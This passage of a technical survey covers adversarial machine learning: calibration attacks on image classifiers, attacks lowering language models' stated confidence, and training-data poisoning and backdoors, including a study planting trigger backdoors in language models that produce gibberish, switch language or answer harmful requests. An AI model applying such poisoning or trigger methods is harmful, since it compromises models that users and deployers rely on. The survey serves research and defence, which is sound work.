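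Both attacks must stay within the perturbation budget and leave the label unchanged. A *maximum miscalibration attack* combines them by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones, as ACE does. A *random confidence attack* picks a random target score for each input and moves the confidence up or down to match it. The resulting scores look more natural but indicate very little about whether an answer is right.

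The damage from maximum miscalibration has a limit. Let q be the model's accuracy and K the number of classes. The wrong answers, a share 1 − q of the total, can reach a confidence of 1 with an accuracy of 0. The right answers, a share q, can't go below a confidence of 1/K, since the predicted class must stay the most probable. The largest possible calibration error is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

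For a two-class spam filter with 90% accuracy this is 0.55, and with 100 classes it is 0.99.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two image networks, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (pictures of objects) and a set of German traffic signs. Their black-box attacker saw the confidence scores and used a version of the Square attack. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, on which ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.1% and the Vision Transformer 93.5%, with or without an attack.

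| Attack | ResNet-50: average queries | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Transformer: average queries | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.916 | 0.052 | – | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 74 | 0.465 | 0.540 | 119 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 16 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 525 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 73 | 0.502 | 0.606 | 105 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
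| Random confidence | 69 | 0.514 | 0.558 | 106 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

Overconfidence did little harm by this measure. When a model is right 88% of the time, raising every score to 1 can produce a calibration error of only about 0.12. The Transformer's confidence scores had been too low before the attack, so raising them improved its calibration. The attack would do much more damage to a less accurate model, and even an accurate model can be dangerous if its few mistakes all come with a confidence near 1.

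The models were no safer on traffic signs, where the maximum miscalibration attack raised calibration error from 0.019 to 0.419 for ResNet-50 and from 0.040 to 0.519 for the Transformer. The attack took about 140 queries per image on each model. In tests of three sizes of ResNet and two of the Transformer, the larger models took more queries to attack but ended up about as badly calibrated as the smaller ones.

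Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence of about 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by 10 percentage points, and 36.5 to raise it by 10 points or as close to that as they could get. For the Transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The shape of the sigmoid may explain the difference. In the example filter, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.8 takes a change of 0.81 in the score, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a change of 2.40.

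Attacks designed for one network were weaker against another. Obadinma and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with underconfidence attacks built against the Transformer. Its calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.104 under the black-box attack and to 0.196 under a white-box one. When they averaged the two networks' outputs, the white-box attack lowered the ensemble's mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its calibration error only from 0.028 to 0.048. Accuracy can't differ from mean confidence by more than the calibration error, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%. The attack kept the labels the same only on the network it was built against, so on the ensemble it amounted to evasion and would have shown up in an accuracy check.

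### Detection and recalibration

Calibration attacks are generally, but not always, harder to detect than ordinary adversarial attacks. Detectors look for statistical traces that alterations to an image leave inside a network. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense correctly classified 98% of images as altered or unaltered under the ordinary Square attack. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% under the underconfidence version and 50.5%, about the same as guessing, under the overconfidence version. Another detector's accuracy fell less, from 98.9% to between 75% and 81%. On the traffic signs, SpectralDefense was still at least 93% accurate against white-box attacks.

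A model's owner might prefer to monitor incoming queries. Eykholt and colleagues' detector looks for an average of 70 or more near-identical images in a row, so it should also work against query-based calibration attacks.

Recalibration, the usual remedy for bad scores, adjusts a trained model's outputs to match its accuracy on known examples. In temperature scaling, the simplest method, the owner divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on clean data. Obadinma and colleagues tested this and other defences against maximum miscalibration. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100. Every row is for ResNet-50 except the last, which covers three larger networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their resistance to evasion.

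| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Recalibration with splines (fitted curves) | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Altered output scores (AAA) | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
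| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three RobustBench models | 62–69% | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Both forms of recalibration worked on clean images but failed under attack. The owner fits the correction before the attack, and the attacker then changes the scores it was fitted to. A single temperature also can't undo this attack, because it would have to raise the scores of right answers and lower those of wrong ones.

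Obadinma and colleagues designed both compression scaling and the adversarial training on calibration attacks. That training did worse than standard adversarial training on this collection. Compression scaling maps low scores into a narrow range of high ones (0.6 might become 0.92, for example), on the assumption that an accurate model should rarely be unsure and that most of the harm comes from lowered scores. AAA, which other researchers had designed to hinder attackers who rely on returned scores, did almost as well as compression scaling.

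The low calibration error for compression scaling doesn't by itself show that the scores are useful. An owner who replaced every score with 0.88 would have a calibration error of about zero both before and after the attack, because the attack doesn't change accuracy, but the scores would be useless. Compression scaling has part of the same effect, because it moves the scores closer together. If it keeps them in the same order, the wrong answers that the attacker moved to the top stay there, and a lender who acts on the most confident answers is no better off. A defence against ACE would have to be judged by selective risk as well as by calibration error.

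### Does training against evasion also protect the scores?

Galil and El-Yaniv tried ACE on an adversarially trained model and found that the training gave no significant protection. After testing 23 models from RobustBench (15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet), Ledda and colleagues argued instead that an owner who has already trained a model to resist evasion needs no special defence for its scores.

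They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p_c · log(p_c), where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For each of 8,000 images from each collection, they used PGD with 150 steps to find the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach within the budget. They call the difference the *uncertainty span*. It covers every attack of this type, since any target score must lie between these two values.

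Their theoretical argument concerns two classes. Suppose that the true probability of class A for a certain input is z, and that an attacker can always shift the model's probability by β. Ordinary training aims for a probability of z. Adversarial training reaches its lowest loss at

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.82. The model's output moves towards one half because a confident answer is penalised more when an attacker can push it the wrong way. An overconfidence attack must then push further to reach any given level of certainty. A two-class model is most uncertain exactly at the boundary between the classes, so if fewer inputs can reach the boundary, an underconfidence attack can make fewer of them maximally uncertain.

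The argument doesn't rule out smaller changes, and the spammer who wanted a human reviewer needed only a small one. It also assumes that training reaches a theoretical equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues describe it as a compass for research, not a final theory.

The average span, or how far an attacker could move a model's uncertainty, ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30 for CIFAR-10, and from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91 for ImageNet. These spans are roughly 15% to 40% of the full scale. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one model with a span of 0.15, because its design hides gradients and the attack may have failed for that reason. All 23 models had undergone adversarial training, so these figures don't show how far an attacker could move an ordinary model's uncertainty.

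Ledda and colleagues also used a signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is underconfident and negative when it is overconfident. The table gives this error for the strongest and weakest of the tested models, as ranked by RobustBench.

| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under evasion | Signed error, no attack | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
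|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet, strongest | 78.9% | 59.6% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, weakest | 52.9% | 25.3% | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

Attacks moved the strongest CIFAR-10 model by only 0.07 or 0.08 in either direction, but its confidence was about 27 points below its accuracy before any attack. Obadinma and colleagues had objected to the same fault and considered such models unsuitable wherever calibration matters. A model's owner could correct a steady bias by recalibrating on clean data. But sharpening the scores multiplies the logits, so it would also restore some of the attacker's ability to move them.

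A model's resistance to evasion also did not reliably predict its trustworthy span. On CIFAR-10, the model with the narrowest span ranked 13th of 15 for accuracy under evasion, and the one with the widest ranked 8th. The model with the widest span also did worst when Ledda and colleagues used overconfidence attacks to disguise pictures from classes the models had never seen. Without an attack, it had an 84% chance of assigning higher uncertainty to a picture from an unknown class than to one from a familiar class. At the full attack budget, that chance fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For the other five models in this test, it fell from 82–84% to 64–68%.

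The studies seem to disagree about adversarial training mainly because they measure different things. Adversarial training narrows the range of scores an attacker can reach, but it protects their order much less, since a small shift is enough to move a wrong answer above a right one. It also makes the scores less accurate when nobody is attacking.

### Weak evasion or a separate kind of attack

Papernot and colleagues' ranking suggests that a confidence attack is an evasion attack that stops early, and *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* likewise describes attacks as getting harder from confidence reduction to targeted misclassification. This is largely right for attacks that cause underconfidence. Obadinma and colleagues minimise the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival, as an attacker would to cause any misclassification. They add only the rule that the label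 must not change. Both attacks need the same access, follow the same gradients and can use the same software. Conversely, *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) reports that attacks cause more misclassification when they maximise the model's uncertainty along with its loss.

Overconfidence attacks don't fit this description, because the attacker moves the input away from the boundary, and if the answer was already wrong, there is nothing left to evade. Overconfidence is also not always the easier goal, since it took 884 queries to raise the Transformer's confidence. To mix up the confidence scores of right and wrong answers, as ACE does, an attacker has to know which answers are right, whereas an attacker who only wants to change a label can start from the model's own answer.

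Evasion attacks harm people who rely on a model's answer, while confidence attacks harm people who rely on its score, such as a reviewer, a lender or a doctor deciding whether to order another test. A confidence attack can also succeed partially, since it has some effect as soon as one wrong answer scores higher than a right one. An evasion attack fails if the input stops just short of the decision boundary.

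Evasion lowers accuracy on the altered inputs, so a model's owner can detect it after learning the true labels. A pure confidence attack does not change accuracy, so the owner would have to check calibration, selective risk or the number of cases sent for review. Confidence attacks mostly use techniques from evasion, but a model can pass a test for evasion even if an attacker can easily distort its scores.

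### Confidence that a language model states in words

Many companies that offer language models don't reveal the probabilities behind an answer. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence, and get a reply such as "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how easily an attacker can lower that number. The attacker's problem is to

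minimise stated confidence(x′), subject to: similarity(x, x′) > τ

where x is the question, x′ the altered question and τ the least similarity in meaning that the attacker must preserve. The attacker needs only the model's written replies.

One group of attacks removes each word of the question in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then alters the most influential words first. One version substitutes synonyms, and another makes changes such as common typing errors. A different attack, ConfidenceTriggers, looks for a string of words that lowers confidence on any question. It starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, tests each on a sample of questions, keeps the best and recombines them, with some random replacements, over many generations. The attacker then adds the winning string to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede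 every user's question. This requires access to the system prompt, which ordinary users lack. Finding the string takes many queries, but it then affects everyone who uses the system.

The tests used medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. The main models were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Obadinma and Zhu report that the attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and that common defences mostly failed or made things worse. The 30% figure is the largest effect, and typical drops were smaller. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

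The attacks also changed many answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been correct. In an image classifier, the score and the label come from the same probabilities, so lowering the score far enough changes the label, and an attacker can keep the label by stopping before that point. A language model writes its answer and its stated confidence separately. An attack that lowers the stated confidence may or may not change the answer, and Obadinma and Zhu didn't require the answer to stay the same. By the definition used for image classifiers, many of their successful attacks were therefore also evasion attacks.

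## From 2017: training attacks that pass the accuracy check

The calibration attacks altered a model's inputs but not the model itself. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead damage the model without changing the accuracy figure its owner checks. Kegelmeyer's clustered label flips did this to a set of decision trees, which is what he meant by a "confidence attack". *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two meanings of the name, defining confidence reduction as manipulation of the training data that both weakens a system's security and lowers its confidence scores.

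### Backdoors

By 2017 many engineers no longer trained their own neural networks. Training could take weeks on expensive hardware, so they paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a finished network and retrained part of it for a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied what a dishonest trainer could do to these customers. In their main scenario, the user specifies the network's design, receives the parameters θ′ from the trainer, and accepts them only if

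accuracy(θ′, validation data) ≥ a*

where a* is the accuracy the user requires. The trainer never sees the validation data. The trainer wants to pass this check with a network that gives a wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger.

The two-feature spam filter can show why the check fails. Suppose that it has a third feature, x3, which is 1 if a message contains a certain nonsense word and 0 otherwise:

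p(spam) = sigmoid(2·x1 − x2 − 10·x3)

Ordinary mail never contains the word, so the filter gives every ordinary message the same p as before. Its accuracy and calibration on ordinary mail therefore do not change, however large the test set. But if a spammer adds the word to the message at (1.5, 0.5), the score drops from 2.5 to −7.5, p drops from 0.924 to 0.0006, and the message goes to the inbox.

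An image network has no spare feature for the trigger, and a trainer who must keep to the user's design can't add a second network to detect it. Gu and colleagues showed that training on poisoned examples can make the existing parameters both classify clean images and respond to the trigger. They first tested this on handwritten digits, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger, and then on US street signs. Their network mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. A downloaded network may therefore keep its backdoor even after the user adapts it to a different task.

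Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the data in a collaborative training scheme and made the network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. That network failed on ordinary images too, so a validation set would have exposed the attack.

### Poison with correct labels

The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* can falsify labels. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who can only contribute images, which a careful person then labels correctly. This is known as clean-label poisoning. The attacker wants the finished network to misclassify one particular, unaltered picture.

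Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker starts with a picture of a dog and looks for a version x that will

minimise distance(features(x), features(target))² + β · distance(x, dog picture)²

where the features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and β sets how closely x must resemble the original picture. To a person, x is still a dog, so it gets the label "dog". To the network, it is almost identical to the fish. When training moves the boundary to put x on the dog side, the fish usually ends up there as well.

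One such image was enough when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. When the victim trained the whole network, its features changed and separated the poison from the target again, so Shafahi and colleagues needed dozens of images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. In both cases, the attacker must know in advance exactly which picture the network will classify.

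Accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. Even if a test set of 10,000 images included the target, the extra error would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Data that teach a network nothing

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) added slight noise to every training image and left the test images unchanged. One network was trained to generate noise that would make a second network, trained on the noisy images, as inaccurate as possible on clean ones. Test accuracy fell from 77.3% to 28.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.3% to 0.25% on handwritten digits, where much larger changes were allowed. Guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits, so the network had learned to pick wrong answers. The paper suggests that an organisation could use such noise to let recipients inspect its data without being able to train a useful model on it.

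Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had the same purpose, to let people post photographs without contributing to somebody's face recognition system. They chose noise that makes training easier:

minimise, over both θ and the noise δ, the average loss(x + δ, y), subject to: |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Training changes a network's parameters mainly in response to its errors. If the noise has already brought the loss on an image close to zero, the network learns little from that image.

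For the spam filter, this would be like adding the nonsense word to every spam message in the training data and to no legitimate ones. A filter could then label all its training examples correctly by looking only at x3. Cross-validation would also give 100% accuracy, because the held-out messages follow the same pattern. But real spam doesn't contain the word, so the filter would deliver all of it.

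Huang and colleagues added either separate noise to each image or one noise pattern to all images in a class, and changed no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 19.9% with separate noise and to 16.4% with one pattern per class. Noise computed with ResNet-18 also worked against three other types of network.

The effect almost disappeared when some of the data stayed clean. With noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a network trained only on the clean 20%, so the noisy images did no harm but added very little. By contrast, Koh and colleagues ruined email filters with only 3% poison. A saboteur using noise would need to control nearly the whole collection, but someone who only wants protection can add noise to their own pictures. In a test where 50 people out of more than 10,000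 were protected this way, a network recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs from the protected group showed the same person, because it had learned general facial features from the others.

Adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) counters this with noise that minimises the loss of adversarial training instead of ordinary training.

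Whether unlearnable examples are a quality attack or a confidence attack depends on which data the owner uses to check accuracy. An owner who cross-validates within the same collection would probably measure high accuracy, at least with one pattern per class, because the held-out images contain the pattern too. In that case it is a confidence attack in Kegelmeyer's sense. If the owner has a separate clean test set, accuracy on it would collapse, as in any quality attack. "Quality attack" describes unlearnable examples better in general, since the network gets most ordinary inputs wrong and its users would soon notice. The clustered label flips are just as ambiguous, but their drop to 60% accuracy is easier to overlook than a drop to 20%.

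### Poisoning a guarantee

Some owners go beyond accuracy and ask for a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing provides one for large networks. The owner adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most common class and the runner-up have probabilities p_A and p_B, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

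radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32, while 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.06. An accuracy check scores both cases the same because the answer is the same.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, computed poison that shrinks this radius for one class. Their attacker changes only that class's training images, by amounts too small to see, and keeps the labels correct. Earlier poison had failed against networks trained for certification. In one test on CIFAR-10, the earlier poison cut the target class's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.4% under ordinary training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained on noisy copies of the images.

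The table shows the new poison's effect on the "ship" class of CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, under three training methods designed to give large certified radii. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned |
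|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the images | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER, which maximises the radius | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv, which uses adversarial training | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

The attack lowers accuracy as well as the radius, so it isn't a pure confidence attack. Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, which exaggerates the loss of robustness. Dividing each average radius by the certified accuracy gives the average among correct answers. For the first method, this average fell from about 0.61 to 0.22, which is still a large drop.

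Mehra and colleagues found that poison computed against one training method also worked against the others. For a linear model with one feature, they proved that the attacker does best by shifting every training example of the class as far as the budget allows, and that shifting half of them twice as far has the same effect.

### The Deferred Poisoning Attack

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, aimed more directly at a network that passes validation and fails after deployment. He and colleagues published a revised version at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. Their attacker can alter the whole training set but doesn't know the victim's network or interfere with its training. The attacker uses a substitute network and alternates between two steps:

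1. Adjust θ to minimise loss(x, y) + loss(x + δ, y).
2. Adjust δ to minimise loss(x + δ, y) − Q(x + δ), subject to: |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel.

The losses keep the network accurate on both clean and poisoned images. Q measures the curvature of the loss around an image. It is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope for each pixel changes as any pixel changes. Subtracting Q rewards noise that increases this curvature.

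Sharp curvature matters because, near a flat point, a change of size h raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × h². Suppose two networks both give the correct class of an image a probability of 0.95, which is a loss of 0.05. With a curvature of 2, a change of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.30 and lowers the probability to 0.74. With a curvature of 20, the same change raises the loss to 2.55 and lowers the probability to 0.08, even though both networks did equally well on the original image.

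The formal argument assumes that the loss is convex around each image, which needn't be true of a neural network, so the evidence for the attack comes mostly from experiments. He and colleagues computed the noise with a VGG16 network and trained several types of network on the poisoned data. The noise changed no pixel by more than 3 of its 255 levels. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They measured robustness as the smallest change that fooled the network, as a percentage of the size of the image. The table shows this percentage for PGD and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary.

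| Data and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Smallest change, PGD | Smallest change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 1.98 → 0.93 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
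| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94% → 89% | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |

On TinyImageNet the attack works as intended. Accuracy holds, and DeepFool needs only about a third of the change it needed before, although the PGD figures fall much less. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG16 lost 14 points of accuracy, which an owner expecting 89% would notice, so He and colleagues are wrong to describe clean and poisoned accuracy as almost the same throughout.

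The poisoned networks also lost more accuracy under random noise. Gaussian noise on the CIFAR-10 test images lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy by 9 points (from 89% to 80%) and the poisoned VGG16's by 30 (from 75% to 45%). The difference was smaller for ResNet18, where the clean network lost 21 points and the poisoned one lost 35.

Those clean networks were weak. The clean ResNet18 in He and colleagues' paper reached 81% on CIFAR-10, while the one in Huang and colleagues' paper reached about 95%, so it isn't clear how well the attack works on a carefully trained network.

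The attacker also needs to poison a large share of the data. In the 2024 version, He and colleagues varied this share for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 20% of the images had little effect. At 40%, accuracy was 87%, only two points below normal, and the change DeepFool needed fell from 1.19 to 0.73. Partial poisoning may therefore make a better confidence attack than full poisoning, which does more damage but lowers accuracy by 14 points.

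Adversarial training helped only partly. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the DeepFool figure from 0.39 to 0.79, still well below the clean network's 1.24. A defence by He and colleagues, which lowers the curvature during training, raised the figure to 1.54 but cut accuracy to 71%.

### A fixed number of documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained each combination with three different random seeds.

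The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

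Clean text rarely contains the trigger, but it could still dilute the poison because different phrases share parameters in a language model. The researchers point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. Similar-looking phrases rarely caused the switch. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the model scored about the same on standard benchmarks as one trained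 without poisoned examples.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In the Pythia experiment, the backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a rate that varied with how the poison had entered the data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours the backdoors triggered were simple. A backdoor that makes a model take a series of harmful actions in a particular situation might need more examples.

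### Which measure moves

The table collects the measures for each attack. "Not reported" means that the measure is not among the main results.

| Attack | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Triggered or targeted inputs | Robustness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered label flips | Cross-validated figure stays near 90% | Falls to about 60% | None | Not reported | Not reported |
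| Backdoor in street sign network | High | Falls by less than 1% | Wrong answers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | High | Hardly changes | One chosen input goes wrong | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unlearnable examples, CIFAR-10 | High by design | Falls from 95% to 20% | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Poisoned certification, "ship" class | Not reported | Falls from 86% to 27% (certified) | None | Average radius falls from 0.521 to 0.059 | Not reported |
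| Deferred poisoning, TinyImageNet | High by design | Stays at 72% | None | DeepFool figure falls from 0.28 to 0.09 | Not reported |
| Backdoor in language model | Not reported | Benchmark scores hardly change | Gibberish, German or harmful answers | Not reported | Not reported |

The calibration column is empty, so these experiments leave half of Harbi and colleagues' definition unsupported. Some of the attacks probably do damage calibration. For example, a network that is right 20% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.9 has a calibration error of at least 0.7. But a backdoor can leave calibration on clean inputs unchanged, as it does in the spam filter.

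He and colleagues also measured the robustness of backdoored networks and concluded that backdoors don't make a network more vulnerable in general, but their figures are less clear. On CIFAR-10, the change that DeepFool needed fell from 1.19 for a clean VGG16 to between 0.64 and 1.01 for five poisoned versions, a much smaller loss of robustness than under deferred poisoning.

### Tests that could expose these attacks

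A test set whose images and labels are independent of the training data would expose clustered label flips and unlearnable examples, both of which cross-validation can miss.

To detect poisoning of a single class, a model's owner needs separate accuracy figures for each class. If certified accuracy on ships falls from 86% to 27% and the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 don't change, overall certified accuracy drops by about 6 points. With MACER, it would drop by only about 1 point, which the owner could easily attribute to chance.

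The owner should be able to detect deferred poisoning by adding noise to the test images or running an evasion attack on the network, but may not know what result to expect. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet18 by 21 points and that of a poisoned VGG16 by 30, so an owner without a clean network of the same type might attribute the larger drop to the network's design.

A random sample of clean inputs is unlikely to reveal a clean-label attack on one picture, and it can't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is usually impractical. Even if the model's owner knew the trigger was three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion combinations to try.

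Detection methods therefore look for side effects of the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removed neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor often relies on them, and then retrained the network on clean data. In some cases this reduced the attack's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy on clean data by only 0.4%. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) computed, for each class, the smallest pattern that would make the network assign every image to that class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others probably has a backdoor. The method works best when the trigger is small, and it relies on a short list of possible answers, which a language model doesn't have.

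Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For some simple types of network, they proved that the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who reads all the parameters.

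## How attacks are classified now, and what the attacker's goal decides

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training and later sends an input that contains the trigger. Sorting attacks only by stage splits a backdoor between two categories, while sorting only by goal groups it with ordinary evasion, which needs no access to training. The general taxonomies since 2018 therefore combine several properties of an attack, but they differ in where they place attacks on confidence scores.

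### From the model to the system around it

In 2018, *SoK*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, reviewed attacks and defences from several research communities that had no common vocabulary. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.) Earlier classification schemes had mostly covered the learning algorithm alone, but Papernot and colleagues followed the data through the whole system. In a driverless car, for example, a camera turns a road sign into an image file, software turns the file into an array of numbers, the model turns the array into class probabilities, and the car brakes. An attacker who can't reach the array may still be able to change it indirectly by putting a sticker on the sign.

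This wider view also changes what counts as damage. Papernot and colleagues consider availability ill-defined for a model in isolation, but it has a clear meaning for a car that relies on the model. If an altered image makes the car stop immediately, one wrong prediction has left the owner unable to use the car. An attacker can therefore use evasion to disrupt a service.

They counted reading the training data as the weakest kind of access to training. This doesn't change the model, but it lets the attacker train a substitute model and test attacks on it in private.

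They took three categories of attacker's goals from general computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and added privacy. Whether an attack breaches confidentiality or privacy depends on who distrusts whom. A firm that sells access to a trading model has a confidentiality problem if a customer copies the model. Patients have a privacy problem if other users of a medical model can find out whose records it was trained on.

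The line between integrity and availability is less clear, and lowering a model's confidence can count as an attack on either. Papernot and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain confidence. An attacker who lowers the confidence below that level gets past the detector, which breaches integrity. But their definition of availability attacks also includes those that reduce the quality of a model's outputs, and they give confidence as an example. They acknowledge that the two goals are closely related and that attackers pursue them with similar methods. Their discussion of integrity also covers general sabotage, such as randomly flipping about 40% of the training labels to make a two-class model worse.

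Biggio and Roli classify attacks in a grid, by the attacker's goal and by the data the attacker controls. They separate integrity attacks from availability attacks by whether the system otherwise works as usual, so general sabotage counts as an availability attack.

| Attacker controls | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | – | Copying the model, or recovering private data from it |
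| Training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | – |

The grid covers only the main attacks, so a blank cell doesn't mean the combination is impossible. The car that stops and the attack on a hospital's extra tests that Ledda and colleagues described both belong in the blank cell for test data and availability. An attack that changes only a score has no cell, because both the integrity and availability columns require a misclassification.

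### NIST separates intentions from results

In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NIST, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than a dozen surveys and reorganised the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. They chose this structure to suit risk assessment, which looks at threats, vulnerabilities and impacts.

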